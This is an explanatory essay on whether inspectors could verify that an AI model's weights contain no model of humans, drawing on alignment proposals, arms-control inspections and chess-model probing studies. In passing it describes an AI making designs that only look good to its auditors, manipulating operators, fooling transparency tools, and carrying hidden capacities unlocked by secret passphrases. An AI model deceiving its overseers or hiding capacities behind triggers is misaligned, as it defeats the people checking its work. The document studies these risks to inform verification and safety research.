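# Verifying that an AI model's weights lack the capacity to model humans

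## The proposal for AI that does not model people

Most AI systems in wide use today learned to predict text that people wrote, and in doing so picked up a good deal about what people tend to believe, what they want, and how they respond to flattery or threats. A small number of researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, have proposed that developers build powerful systems for science, engineering and mathematics and keep those systems from learning about people.

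A technical model is meant to work only on science, engineering or mathematics and not to model people. It should contain no human models, which are internal representations that help a system predict or influence what people believe, want or do. It should also lack theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behavior.

Narrow systems close to this description already exist. *Building an AI Polymath*, an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, lists AlphaFold, ESM and ChemBERTa as specialized scientific models with deep knowledge of their domains. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it can do that without any model of what a biologist wants. The proposal is for much broader systems that could do open-ended design work across whole fields of engineering. If states or companies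 agreed to build only AI that does not model people, each party would want a way to confirm that the others were complying.

### Why a system might be safer without a model of people

Kumar and Garrabrant made the fullest case for AI that does not model people in *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in February 2019. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* presented the essay as a call to start prioritizing approaches that work without human models. The essay's position is a little milder. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more of this work alongside research that relies on human models, and they did not consider their arguments decisive.

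Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument concerns audits. Suppose engineers ask a very capable AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They test it on invented cities first, and the designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should then build its design for the real city depends on whether the system models people. The engineers can judge a design only by how good it looks to them. A system that knows a lot about transit and nothing about engineers can make a design look good mainly by making it good. A system that also knows what engineers approve of could instead produce a design that only looks good, which may be easier than producing one that is good.

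Bayes' rule puts the point in numbers:

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) / P(looks good)

An example with invented figures shows how human review can weaken when a system models people. One candidate design in five is good, and nine in ten of the good ones look good to the engineers. If only one bad design in ten looks good, a design that passes the engineers' review has about a 69% chance of being good. If the system knows its judges well enough that six bad designs in ten look good, that chance falls to about 27%, even with the same engineers and the same review. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. When a system models people, its outputs share more information with the human judgment that is supposed to check them, which makes the audit less independent.

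Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models does not eliminate the problem. Engineers who find a flaw will reject the design, debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favors systems whose flaws the engineers miss. They think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that aims directly at approval. The same pressure would affect any inspection regime, since a developer who may retrain and resubmit a model until it passes is selecting, perhaps unintentionally, for models that pass.

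The second argument is about manipulation. A badly built system might break into computers that its makers thought secure, conceal what it is doing, or manipulate its operators into giving way. A good psychological model makes all of this easier because the system can use it to predict what people will overlook and how they will react. The proposal states, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima, 2025) raises a similar concern, and proposes that safety evaluations measure theory of mind because models might deceive their developers or users.

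It is less clear how far manipulation depends on psychology. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The researchers traced the advantage to the speed and quantity of information that the systems deployed. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A system with many facts and little grasp of psychology might therefore still be persuasive. The experiments cannot settle this, because they tested ordinary frontier systems and included no persuader that lacked a human model. But they do suggest that removing the human model would reduce the danger of manipulation without eliminating it.

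Kumar and Garrabrant had other reasons for avoiding human models. A bug in a system that holds human values could turn it against those values, and outsiders could threaten the things it values. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself deserve moral concern. A system that predicts agents may also be somewhat more likely to contain agents.

They thought a developer should decide early whether an AI should model people, since it is important to do this very well if it is a good idea and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one. They thought an AI that learns in a virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. They also listed reasons that avoiding human models is hard. It is not obvious how to put such a system to good use, or how to specify a task for it without relying on its knowledge of what people mean,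 and even puzzles carry some information about the people who set them.

### STEM AI

About fifteen months later, another MIRI researcher turned the idea into a training recipe. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called it "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems from these fields, while people use transparency tools to ensure that the model "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox." These tools are methods for working out what a network is computing by examining its internals. The hope, as Kumar and Garrabrant described, is that the model would be far less able to trick its makers.

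The choice of training problems would not be enough because, as Hubinger points out, a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still create other models that might consider things outside it. He saw two ways to respond. One is to prevent any mesa-optimization, in which a trained network develops an internal process that searches for ways to reach some objective. The other is to allow such a process only if it is myopic, meaning that it picks its output by a fixed standard, regardless of the output's later consequences. He hoped that either condition would be easier to enforce without human models, since modeling an agent such as a person makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

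Hubinger's check uses transparency tools to find what a model represents internally on the problems its operators give it. An inspector checking compliance with an agreement would need to know what the model could represent on any problem, which is much harder to establish. Discussing a different proposal in the same paper, Hubinger doubts that transparency tools would remain reliable against a deceptive model that tries to trick them. Relying on them would therefore be partly circular, because they are most trustworthy on a model that lacks the capacity for such tricks, and whether the model has that capacity is part of what the inspector wants to find out.

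*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that understands material objects and technology but may model minds only in a restricted way. According to the entry, its builders might need, among other things, a reliable way to detect every time the AI tries to model a human or anything that humans have partly affected. The entry does not describe how to build such a detector.

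Hubinger also asked whether STEM AI could compete with less restricted systems. The cost of training would depend on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with, say, language, and confining a system to technical problems could severely limit its uses. If training on general text makes a model better at engineering, or if customers want an engineering model they can talk to, a developer gains by secretly including some of the forbidden material, and an inspector has more reason to check for it.

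### What the restriction gives up

The main argument against the proposal is that developers would have to forgo much of a useful safety measure, which is grading a system's reasoning during training as well as its results. Grading results can require almost no human involvement. For example, a computer program can check a proof, and a simulator can score a bridge. But a system graded only on its results may reach them by methods its developers would reject if they saw them. Grading the reasoning guards against this, but it also exposes the system to information about people. Nobody has written down a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on human judgment, so the grades carry information about what the graders notice, prefer and miss, and training pushes the system to learn it.

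How much a system learns about people from human grades depends on its task. A marketing system has to model people anyway, so the grades would add little. For a physics system, they might be the largest single source of information about people.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that it makes the overseer's remaining job easier. An overseer who allows a system to model humans has to distinguish honest uses of that model from manipulative ones, and the two may look much alike inside the system. An overseer who rules out human models entirely only has to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, and these ought to differ more. The reply is fair, but it assumes that somebody can find a human model in a system that has one. It also weakens as systems grow more capable. A system with goals of its own and a use for more resources would have reason to study the people around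 it, even if it knew little about them at the start.

Other safety researchers have taken the opposite approach. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* proposes a predictive model that would explain everything from the motion of particles to human behavior, partly so that it can serve as a guardrail and estimate whether an action would harm people. A technical model could not make that estimate. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that the restricted design seemed too improbable to be worth much thought for the time being. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and he thought it would take either a very well-coordinated world or a very well-coordinated group that had taken over the world. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because he thought a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people already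 has something deeply wrong with it. A verified agreement would be one form of the coordination he described, but it would not address his doubt about how much the restriction helps.

### Some terms from machine learning

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation built from simple arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine what it computes. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. They are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has copied the model.

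A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the network goes through an enormous body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it did. For a text of N tokens it is usually

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

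The loss at a position is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 1.39 if it gives it 0.25. The training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. If the next word of a story depends on what a character mistakenly believes, some representation of that belief lowers the loss, so training will tend to produce one even though no one tells the network to learn about people.

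Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, usually to give it a skill or style it lacks. It costs a small fraction of what pretraining does, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between an input and its output. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A model of humans stored in the weights may have no effect on the activations while the network is working on a turbine blade, and appear in them only when an input involves someone's intentions.

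### The claim and the two parties

Verification involves a developer, who trained the model and claims that it complies with the agreement, and an inspector, who checks that claim and may not trust the developer. The inspector might be a national regulator, an international agency or the technical staff of a rival government.

The inspector's options depend on what the developer hands over. With query access, the inspector sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, while the developer keeps the model on its own machines. Access to the weights allows far more, because the inspector can then run the model at will, read its activations and fine-tune it. Training records, such as code, logs and copies of the weights saved during training, give evidence of how the model was made. The training data shows what the model could have learned from, provided that the data is real and complete.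 Weights and data are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a company or a state will not readily show them to a competitor. The inspector also needs to check that any material received is authentic, because it comes from the party under suspicion.

The sentence that the inspector has to confirm is this:

> The weights the developer presented contain no model of humans and no capacity for theory of mind, including any that does not appear in ordinary use.

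The sentence is about the weights, so a model that merely declines to discuss people does not satisfy it. The last clause covers both knowledge that the developer hid on purpose and knowledge that the developer never knew was there. The word "no" is too strict, because even technical problems contain traces of the people who wrote them. A workable agreement would have to replace "no" with a stated amount.

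## Why an absence is harder to prove than a public product is to spot

Governments that wanted to keep AI from learning about people could write at least two kinds of rule. A product rule would forbid companies to sell AI assistants to the public, while a weights rule would forbid anyone to hold weights with a capacity to model humans. Both would cover some of the same systems, but inspectors would have to do very different work to check compliance with each.

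A consumer assistant is easy to spot because its maker has to offer it to the public. The company lists it in app stores, advertises it, publishes a price and runs a website where anyone can type a question. Users post screenshots, and reviewers compare it with its rivals. Without the company's cooperation or access to the weights, an inspector who suspects a breach can buy a subscription, ask for advice about a quarrel with a sister, and keep the receipt and the reply as evidence. The company may still argue about definitions, since a help window inside engineering software might not count as a consumer assistant, but it can't deny that the product is on sale.

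Success is enough to prove a breach under the weights rule, too. Suppose the inspector describes an engineer who sets a furnace to 200 degrees and goes home, and a colleague who turns it up to 300 without telling her. One correct guess about what temperature the engineer will expect the next morning might be luck. But if the model keeps getting such cases right when the inspector has just written them, it has some theory of mind and the developer's claim is false.

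An inspector learns much less from a model's failures than from its successes. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the capacity, that the inspector used an unfamiliar format, or that the developer trained the model to answer such questions badly. Even a thousand wrong answers don't rule out any of these explanations. They can put a statistical upper limit on how often the capacity would appear on similar inputs, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of input.

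Written out, a breach has the same logical form under both rules:

The product rule is broken if a consumer assistant is on the market. The weights rule is broken if, after some modification within the agreed limits, the weights model people when given some input.

An official who certifies that no consumer assistant is on sale is asserting an absence, as is one who certifies that a model's weights lack a capacity. The first absence is easier to establish because a product that customers can't find is hardly on the market. An inspector who has looked wherever customers look and found nothing has good grounds for the certificate. An inspector checking weights for a capacity has no comparable place to look.

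### What the inspector would have to search

The weights rule covers every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 100 tokens long, about a paragraph, is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470

There are more possible prompts than atoms in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10^80. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but the inspector can't skip them, because a developer who wanted to hide a capacity could train the model to show it only after a meaningless string.

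The rule also has to cover changes made to the weights after the inspection. If a little fine-tuning brings the capacity back, a model that passed every test could be in breach a week later. But the agreement can't cover every modification, since enough further training could turn almost any large network into a model of people. It would have to limit how much modification it covers, and the inspector would then have to consider every modification within that limit as well as every input.

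The outward features of a model's weights don't show whether it can model humans. A network's design fixes its file size before training starts, so two networks of the same design produce files of the same size, even if one was trained on protein structures and the other on personal letters. The numbers in the two files also look much alike to the eye. Running either network takes about the same amount of arithmetic per token, so electricity use doesn't distinguish them either.

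The inspector may also have the wrong weights, because a developer could submit one set and use another. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists making sure that the inspector tests the correct model among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's AI. It adds that monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every copy in use, and that secret data centers may be hard to detect. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to verify that the computing a state declares complies with the rules, and separately that the state is doing no large-scale computing it hasn't declared, which even a perfect test of the declared model can't show.

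Developers also have a stronger motive to hide a human model inside an engineering system than to hide a consumer product, because they would keep their customers and any commercial advantage the hidden model brings. Baker and colleagues therefore ask whether verification would work against states determined to conceal a breach. They consider staff interviews and whistleblower programs, among other methods. These two could expose a plot to hide a capacity, but not a capacity that arose by accident and that nobody on the staff had noticed.

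### Whether the question has an answer at all

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that might seem to make the inspector's task impossible in principle. He proved that no general procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. "Shows theory of mind on some input" looks like such a property.

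Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether an absence can be proved, because it depends on programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited length and then stops. Since there are finitely many tokens and a maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, and somebody with unlimited time could run them all and record the outputs. This is true even for long answers if the model always picks its most probable token and can look back over only a limited stretch of text, because it then has finitely many possible states and must eventually stop or repeat itself. The theorem also leaves open whether someone can prove a property of one particular program, and an inspector usually has one particular model to check.

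Whether a model's weights lack the capacity to model humans has an answer in principle, but nobody could find it by exhaustive checking. If the developer had trained the model to reveal what it knows about people only after a secret passphrase of ten random tokens, an inspector would have about 10^47 passphrases to try. At a billion per second, that would take about 3 × 10^30 years. Even with a complete table of outputs, someone would still have to judge which of them revealed a model of people.

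A single proof can cover every case at once, and researchers have proved simple properties of small networks this way. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property, and "contains no model of humans" is far too vague. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant behaviors in some kinds of network that no efficient inspection will find.

### Absences that inspectors do verify

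Some absences can still be verified, as arms control inspectors have done for decades. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear arms let inspectors use radiation detectors to check that objects declared non-nuclear really were. New START, signed in 2010, developed the technique further.

*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) reports a field trial of a more ambitious version. In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) staged a mock inspection at a former air defense site near Menzingen, Switzerland. The imagined treaty required both sides to move nuclear weapons away from the bases whose aircraft and missiles would carry them. The inspectors had to confirm that this site held no nuclear weapons.

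Much of the work was simple. The inspectors walked around with a site diagram and looked for buildings missing from it. They ruled out a radio building largely because of its narrow door and stairs. One inspector partly lifted a pallet, which suggested that the box on it weighed less than 100 kilograms, a strong sign that it held no warhead. Podvig calls visual inspection "surprisingly effective". It works because nuclear weapons are heavy and too bulky to fit through a narrow door.

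For containers that the inspectors could not open, they used radiation. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues (2023), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, describe the measurements, which took place in four bunkers. Two contained radioactive stand-ins for weapon material and two contained empty containers, and the inspectors did not know which were which. In the neutron test they first counted the natural background, B, and then counted again beside the container. Random counts of this kind scatter by about the square root of their average, so a rule that raises an alarm at four standard deviations above background sets the threshold at roughly

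B + 4√B

The threshold was 28 counts in 150 seconds. The container with a neutron source gave 4,485, well above the threshold. The empty container gave 45, and the inspectors recorded an anomaly. After the exercise, with all the sources gone, they measured the same bunker again and got 1.5 counts. Neutrons had been leaking in from the bunker next door. The site had no nuclear weapons, but the official result of the mock inspection was that the inspectors could not confirm their absence.

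The gamma-ray test correctly cleared its empty container, but the reading in the range used to detect plutonium was 130 counts above background, close to the alarm threshold of 146. The reading was probably this high because the inspectors, who couldn't move the container, had measured the background with the detector facing a wall and the container with the detector facing the doors.

The gamma-ray test also had a safeguard against concealment. A host could hide uranium behind thick metal, so the inspectors put a radioactive source of known strength on the far side of the container and measured how much of its radiation came through. If the container blocked too much, the result would be "inconclusive" rather than an absence of uranium. An inspector questioning an AI model has no equally direct way to tell whether something is blocking the answers.

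Lepowsky and colleagues point out that a host could still cheat by hiding a radioactive source nearby while the inspectors measured the background, which would raise the threshold and let real plutonium pass. The host could also store weapons in pieces too small for the inspectors to examine.

The Menzingen experiment involved an easier problem than verifying that a whole country has no nuclear weapons. Its hypothetical treaty covered a small number of known storage sites, with distinctive security fences that satellites can photograph. Podvig writes that confirming absence across an entire state would mean opening virtually any facility to inspection.

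### Undeclared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, tries to reach conclusions about entire countries. One of its main tools is a cotton cloth ten centimeters square. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* explains that inspectors wipe it across surfaces to collect dust, in which laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. The laboratories can also examine single particles to learn the mix of uranium or plutonium isotopes, which reveals what process the material went through. The inspectors swipe their own clothes first, in case they brought particles with them.

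The method began in Iraq in the 1990s. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, bombing had destroyed a nuclear facility and inspectors could not take ordinary samples, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which revealed what the plant had been doing. The head of the agency's laboratory compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen, where some dust remains however well it is cleaned.

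Iran was a harder case. In June 2025 the IAEA reported on three undeclared locations where inspectors had found uranium particles. Iran had tried to sanitize the locations, which impeded the agency's work, but the agency still concluded that they had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. The particles helped prove the presence of nuclear work many years after it had ended.

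The standard in IAEA (2025), a report on Iran, is a finding of "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" in a state, which is weaker than a statement that no such material exists. The IAEA combines this with a finding that declared material has stayed in peaceful use to reach what it calls the broader conclusion. That conclusion normally requires the state to have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 2024, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. In 2026, the EU reported 75 states with a broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation.

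These conclusions depend on continued access. IAEA (2026) records that the agency warned Iran in January that, without declarations and inspections, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. Before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, the agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Later in 2026, the agency still could not rule out diversion, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Physicists know how to detect minute traces of this material, but once inspectors lost access, they could no longer account for hundreds of kilograms of it.

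### What weights lack

The plutonium in a nuclear warhead constantly emits neutrons. An owner can shield or move it, but can't remove the warhead's fissile material and still have a nuclear weapon. A capacity stored in weights may produce no sign until the right input arrives, and inspectors know of no emission or residue that every model of humans must leave in a network. If researchers found an internal trace that a developer could not erase without also erasing the capacity, detecting that capacity would be much more like detecting plutonium.

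Secrecy was also less of a problem for the nuclear inspectors at Menzingen, because an empty bunker contains no weapon design to protect. Podvig considers it a major benefit of the arrangement that neither side has to reveal anything about its weapons. An inspector of model weights has to examine what the developer wants to keep secret, whether or not the developer is complying.

AI does need physical chips for training and use. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues consider security features built into the chips, as well as network taps and power meters attached from outside. Such monitoring could limit where someone might train a large secret model. But a chip does the same kind of arithmetic on a chemistry textbook as on a novel, so counting chips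 can't show which one a model was trained on. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips and then test those, so the inspectors still depend on the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is so young that many important properties may remain impossible to verify effectively, even with the right model and a secure place to test it. The monitoring that Baker and colleagues study also covers thousands of chips running for months, and adding a forbidden skill to a finished model might take far fewer.

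Podvig observes that on-site inspections in arms control rarely uncover a violation directly, and that the most reliable warning has been a state's refusal to cooperate. This lesson applies fairly well to AI, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as evidence of a breach or define it as a breach in itself. This would put pressure on a developer who was hiding something, but refusal would be weaker evidence than in the nuclear case, because an honest developer also has reason to keep inspectors away from weights that a rival could steal. The approach would also miss a developer who cooperated but whose weights contained a model of humans that no one had noticed.

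### What the product rule leaves out

A defender of the weights rule can reply that the product rule is easy to check partly because it covers so little. A company could take its assistant off the market but keep using it to prepare for negotiations with suppliers. An intelligence service could use an assistant to write to foreign voters, who would see only the messages. Neither use involves an app listing or a price, so a test purchase would not detect it.

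Governments could extend the product rule to private use, but the rule would lose much of its convenience because inspectors would again have to find every copy in operation. It would still be easier to enforce than the weights rule. People know when they are using a system, so a whistleblower or a leaked transcript could expose them, and inspectors would not have to prove anything about what the weights could do on other inputs.

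How much the gap matters depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. If governments mainly fear assistants that manipulate millions of customers, a ban on sales would address a large part of the problem, and inspectors could find violations by buying the products. Kumar and Garrabrant, however, were worried about a system that misleads the engineers who check its work, which can happen inside the developer's offices before a product goes on sale.

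## What counts as a capacity to model humans

An inspector can't test for a capacity until someone has defined it, and systems hold different kinds of information about people. A program that designs footbridges needs data on how much a crowd weighs, while a sales chatbot may estimate how much a customer would pay. If an agreement's definition of a human model includes the weight of a crowd, it would prohibit most civil engineering programs. A definition limited to systems that talk to people would exclude the transit-planning system that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, which could mislead its engineers with a drawing.

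### Four kinds of knowledge about people

The least worrying kind of capacity to model humans is factual knowledge about people and societies, such as how hard a hand can grip or how many people live in Lagos. A technical model could hardly design a door handle or a city's water supply without such facts. They describe people in general and reveal little about what a particular person will do. An agreement couldn't exempt all facts, though, because some, such as certain findings in psychology textbooks, describe what makes people comply with requests.

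A system can also learn statistical regularities in how people behave, such as when commuters travel or how late drivers brake. Chess is unusually well suited to measuring this, because websites have recorded millions of games along with a rating of each player's strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes nine neural networks, together called Maia, trained to predict the next move a person would make. Each network learned from 12 million games within one band of ratings and did best on players near that band, with peak accuracies between about 51% and 53%. A network can do this by learning how players of a certain strength tend to move, without representing what any of them is thinking.

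Theory of mind covers false beliefs as well as true ones, and psychologists test children for it with a short story. Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "under the couch" has only reported where the sandwich is, while one who says "on the table" seems to have kept track of Sally's belief separately from the sandwich's actual location and used that belief to predict what she will do.

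Passing such a test doesn't settle whether an AI model has theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers use the term in two ways. Some mean that a system gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches them by the same computation. A lookup table of stored products can answer multiplication problems correctly without multiplying. A model might also pass by naming the table just because sandwiches are found on tables more often than under couches, without tracking Sally at all.

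Hu and colleagues want evaluations to test how a model computes its answers, which makes sense if the aim is to understand minds. For an agreement, the better definition is probably successful prediction in new situations, because a system that can predict and exploit false beliefs in such situations is dangerous whether or not it works the way people do. This definition would also exclude a lookup table.

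Some engineering problems have the same structure as Sally's story. Suppose a database keeps copies of its records on several servers, and a record changes while one server is offline. An engineer debugging the system has to work out what the offline server will report when it returns. A model that can do this might use the same internal mechanisms to track people's outdated beliefs. A ban on all such tracking would rule out ordinary software engineering, while a ban that applied only to people would work only if a model could track outdated records without also being able to track outdated beliefs.

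Finally, a system may model the person currently using it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, with 94% to 98% accuracy. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached 92% to 98% with a simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the conversations and had no access to the chatbot. Language models had written those conversations while playing users with known attributes, so the wording revealed the attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user.

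Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal state and observing how its behavior changes. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three open models and 13 attributes of the user. Altering a model's internal estimate of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

A system's model of its user can be inaccurate. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, inferred users' gender and English proficiency from conversations more accurately than a baseline that always guessed the most common group, but did not beat that baseline on age, education or marital status. An agreement should probably count inaccurate user models too, since a system that adapts its answers to a mistaken picture of the user is still adapting them to a person.

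### A chess model that estimated its players

A model can learn about people from data that never mentions them. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on chess moves alone and found that they had learned to estimate the players' skill.

The training data consisted of 16 million games people had played on Lichess, a free chess website. Each game was a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model had to predict the next character from a vocabulary of 32. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. The larger model had 50 million weights in 16 layers, which is tiny by current standards, and Karvonen trained it in 38 hours on four graphics cards. After training, it made legal moves 99.8% of the time and had a win rate of 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish,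 a leading chess program.

Lichess rates its players, so Karvonen could check whether the model's activations contained information about their strength. He trained a linear probe, which multiplies each of the 512 activations in a layer by its own coefficient and adds up the results. The probe classified White, between turns 25 and 35, as rated either below 1550 or above 2050. In an earlier version of the task, the probe estimated White's exact rating and was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a network with random weights. That comparison was hard to interpret because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method could not be very far off.

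On the two-way task, the probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a randomly initialized network of the same design. The untrained network had learned nothing about chess, but its activations depended on the moves it received, so a probe could get some information from them. Training accounts for the difference of about 21 percentage points.

Garg argues that researchers should compare a probe with the best prediction that simple features of the input allow, which is a different baseline from a random network. Chess notation contains such features. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models, which work from short sequences of moves, to identify a player's skill level with up to 31.7% accuracy from the first 16 half-moves. That figure isn't comparable with Karvonen's, because he sorted players into only two groups. But it suggests that simple features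 of the text can partly predict a player's strength, and a comparison with random weights doesn't show how much.

Karvonen's steering experiment provides stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model uses the information. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, subtracted one average from the other, and called the difference the skill vector. During play, he added a multiple of it to the model's activations:

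new activations = old activations + α × (average in high-skill games − average in low-skill games)

A positive α should make the model continue the game as if the players were stronger, and a negative α as if they were weaker. Karvonen kept the changes small enough that more than 98% of the moves were still legal. He had the larger model play 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its weakest level, counting a draw as half a win.

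| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The most revealing games began with 20 random moves, which look like terrible play. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. The model probably continued these games as a weak player would, although it could play better. Adding the skill vector raised its win rate by a factor of 2.6.

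The experiment doesn't quite show that the model represents a person. Strong and weak players reach different kinds of positions, and the skill vector may partly encode that difference. A model that represents the player as weak would also make nearly the same predictions as one that represents only the play in this game as weak, because moves are the only information either model receives about a player.

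### Why predicting moves rewards an estimate of the player

Karvonen didn't ask the model to estimate skill. It learned to do so because the estimate helps it predict the next move:

P(next move | game so far) = Σ P(next move | game so far, skill) × P(skill | game so far)

The sum runs over all possible skill levels. Any approximation of this calculation will lower a network's loss, even if the network does not do the full sum explicitly.

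Suppose that in some chess position, strong players castle 80% of the time and weak players 30%, and those who don't castle all make the same other move. Half the players are strong. A model that can't distinguish the two groups does best by giving castling a probability of 55%, for an average loss of about 0.69. With each player's strength as an input, the average loss would fall to about 0.56. Earlier moves reveal strength only partly, so the actual reduction would be smaller, but training would reward it at every such position.

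The same reasoning applies to ordinary text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that predicting what someone writes can involve inferring the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then shape the model's output much as they would shape the writer's words. A letter reveals many traits of its writer, compared with the one trait that chess moves reveal about a player.

### Whether an estimate of chess skill should count

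Karvonen's model contains a human model under a literal reading of the definition, because it has an internal representation that helps it predict what people do.

However, it would be odd for governments to treat this network as a danger. It estimates a single quantity, and as far as the experiments show, it can't represent what a player wants or mistakenly believes about the board. Nobody could use it to manipulate an inspector through flattery. An agreement that prohibited it would also prohibit nearly every model trained on records of human work.

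Karvonen's chess model played far below its ability after random moves, probably because it processed them as the moves of weak players. An engineering model trained on human designs could do something similar with more serious results. It might infer from a clumsy request that the engineer was inexperienced, and then produce a design that an inexperienced engineer would produce or accept. Estimating what the reader will notice is also close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared in an audit.

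An agreement could reasonably permit a model to estimate chess skill, but it should limit the model's estimates of the people who check or use its work. A rule based only on whether the model represents people at all can't make that distinction.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

Karvonen's model learned about players because it had to predict their moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a chess program trained without any human games. AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, and improved by playing against itself, so an estimate of a human player's strength would not have helped it in training. It later beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

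AlphaZero still came to resemble human players in some ways. During training it discovered, and frequently played, all 12 of the most popular human openings, presumably because they are good openings. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that also learns from self-play, chose the same move as a human player up to 46% of the time. These similarities are not evidence that either system models humans.

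Leela and Maia differed more clearly in how their accuracy varied with the player's rating. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Maia's accuracy depended on how far the players' ratings were from the band it had learned from. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) later gave a single network both players' ratings as input, so that it could predict different moves for players with different ratings in the same position. An inspector could similarly check whether a system's answers change with the person when the technical problem stays the same.

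AlphaZero predicts another agent in one sense, because its search evaluates the opponent's possible replies. But it trains by playing against itself, and both sides see the same board, so nothing in training teaches it about false beliefs.

Few technical fields could copy this method completely. The rules of chess are short and complete, so a program can generate all the data it needs. A program can also check proofs or simulate circuits, but it can't work out from rules alone how a new steel alloy behaves after 20 years in seawater. It needs measurements that people chose to make and reports that people wrote.

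### What puzzles, code and specifications give away

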